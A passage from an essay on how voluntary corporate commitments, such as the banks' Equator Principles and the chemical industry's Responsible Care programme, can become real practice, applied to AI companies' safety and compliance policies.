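An AI company that creates a compliance team to satisfy a law could have the same experience, depending largely on whom it hires. People who know how to test models and care about the results may gradually turn a formal report into a real review, while people hired only to complete the report probably won't. A real review can also become a formality. When people who believe in a policy resign together, as many of OpenAI's safety researchers did in 2024, the policy may survive with nobody left who wants to carry it out.

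Banks provide an example in which outsiders did more of the work. In 2003 ten large banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary promise to assess the social and environmental risks of big projects they financed, such as dams and pipelines. Critics suspected that the banks mainly wanted to improve their image. Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert (2012) studied how people inside and outside the banks talked about the principles, in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*

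They concluded that once a bank had publicly described itself as responsible, campaigners could hold it to that description, and it was awkward for the bank to reply that it hadn't meant it. Staff responsible for the principles could use the same statements to argue for putting the principles into practice. Commitment grew in small steps, although some banks may have planned to do very little when they signed.

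The study shows how a bank can come to take a policy more seriously, but it relies heavily on participants' accounts and doesn't measure whether the dams and pipelines did less harm. A bank could assess every project carefully and still finance nearly all of them. That bank would have closed what Bromley and Powell call the gap between policy and practice, but not the gap between means and ends.

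Time alone doesn't turn a promise into action either. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme ran for more than a decade without its members cutting pollution faster than other companies. By contrast, the government agency had new employees who wanted to use the formula, and the banks had campaigners who kept quoting their words back to them. Both changes still took years, while an AI company may replace its strongest model within months. A safety team that waits for a ceremonial policy to affect decisions could see several launches go by, so it makes sense to pick one clause outsiders can check and get the company to follow it at the next launch.
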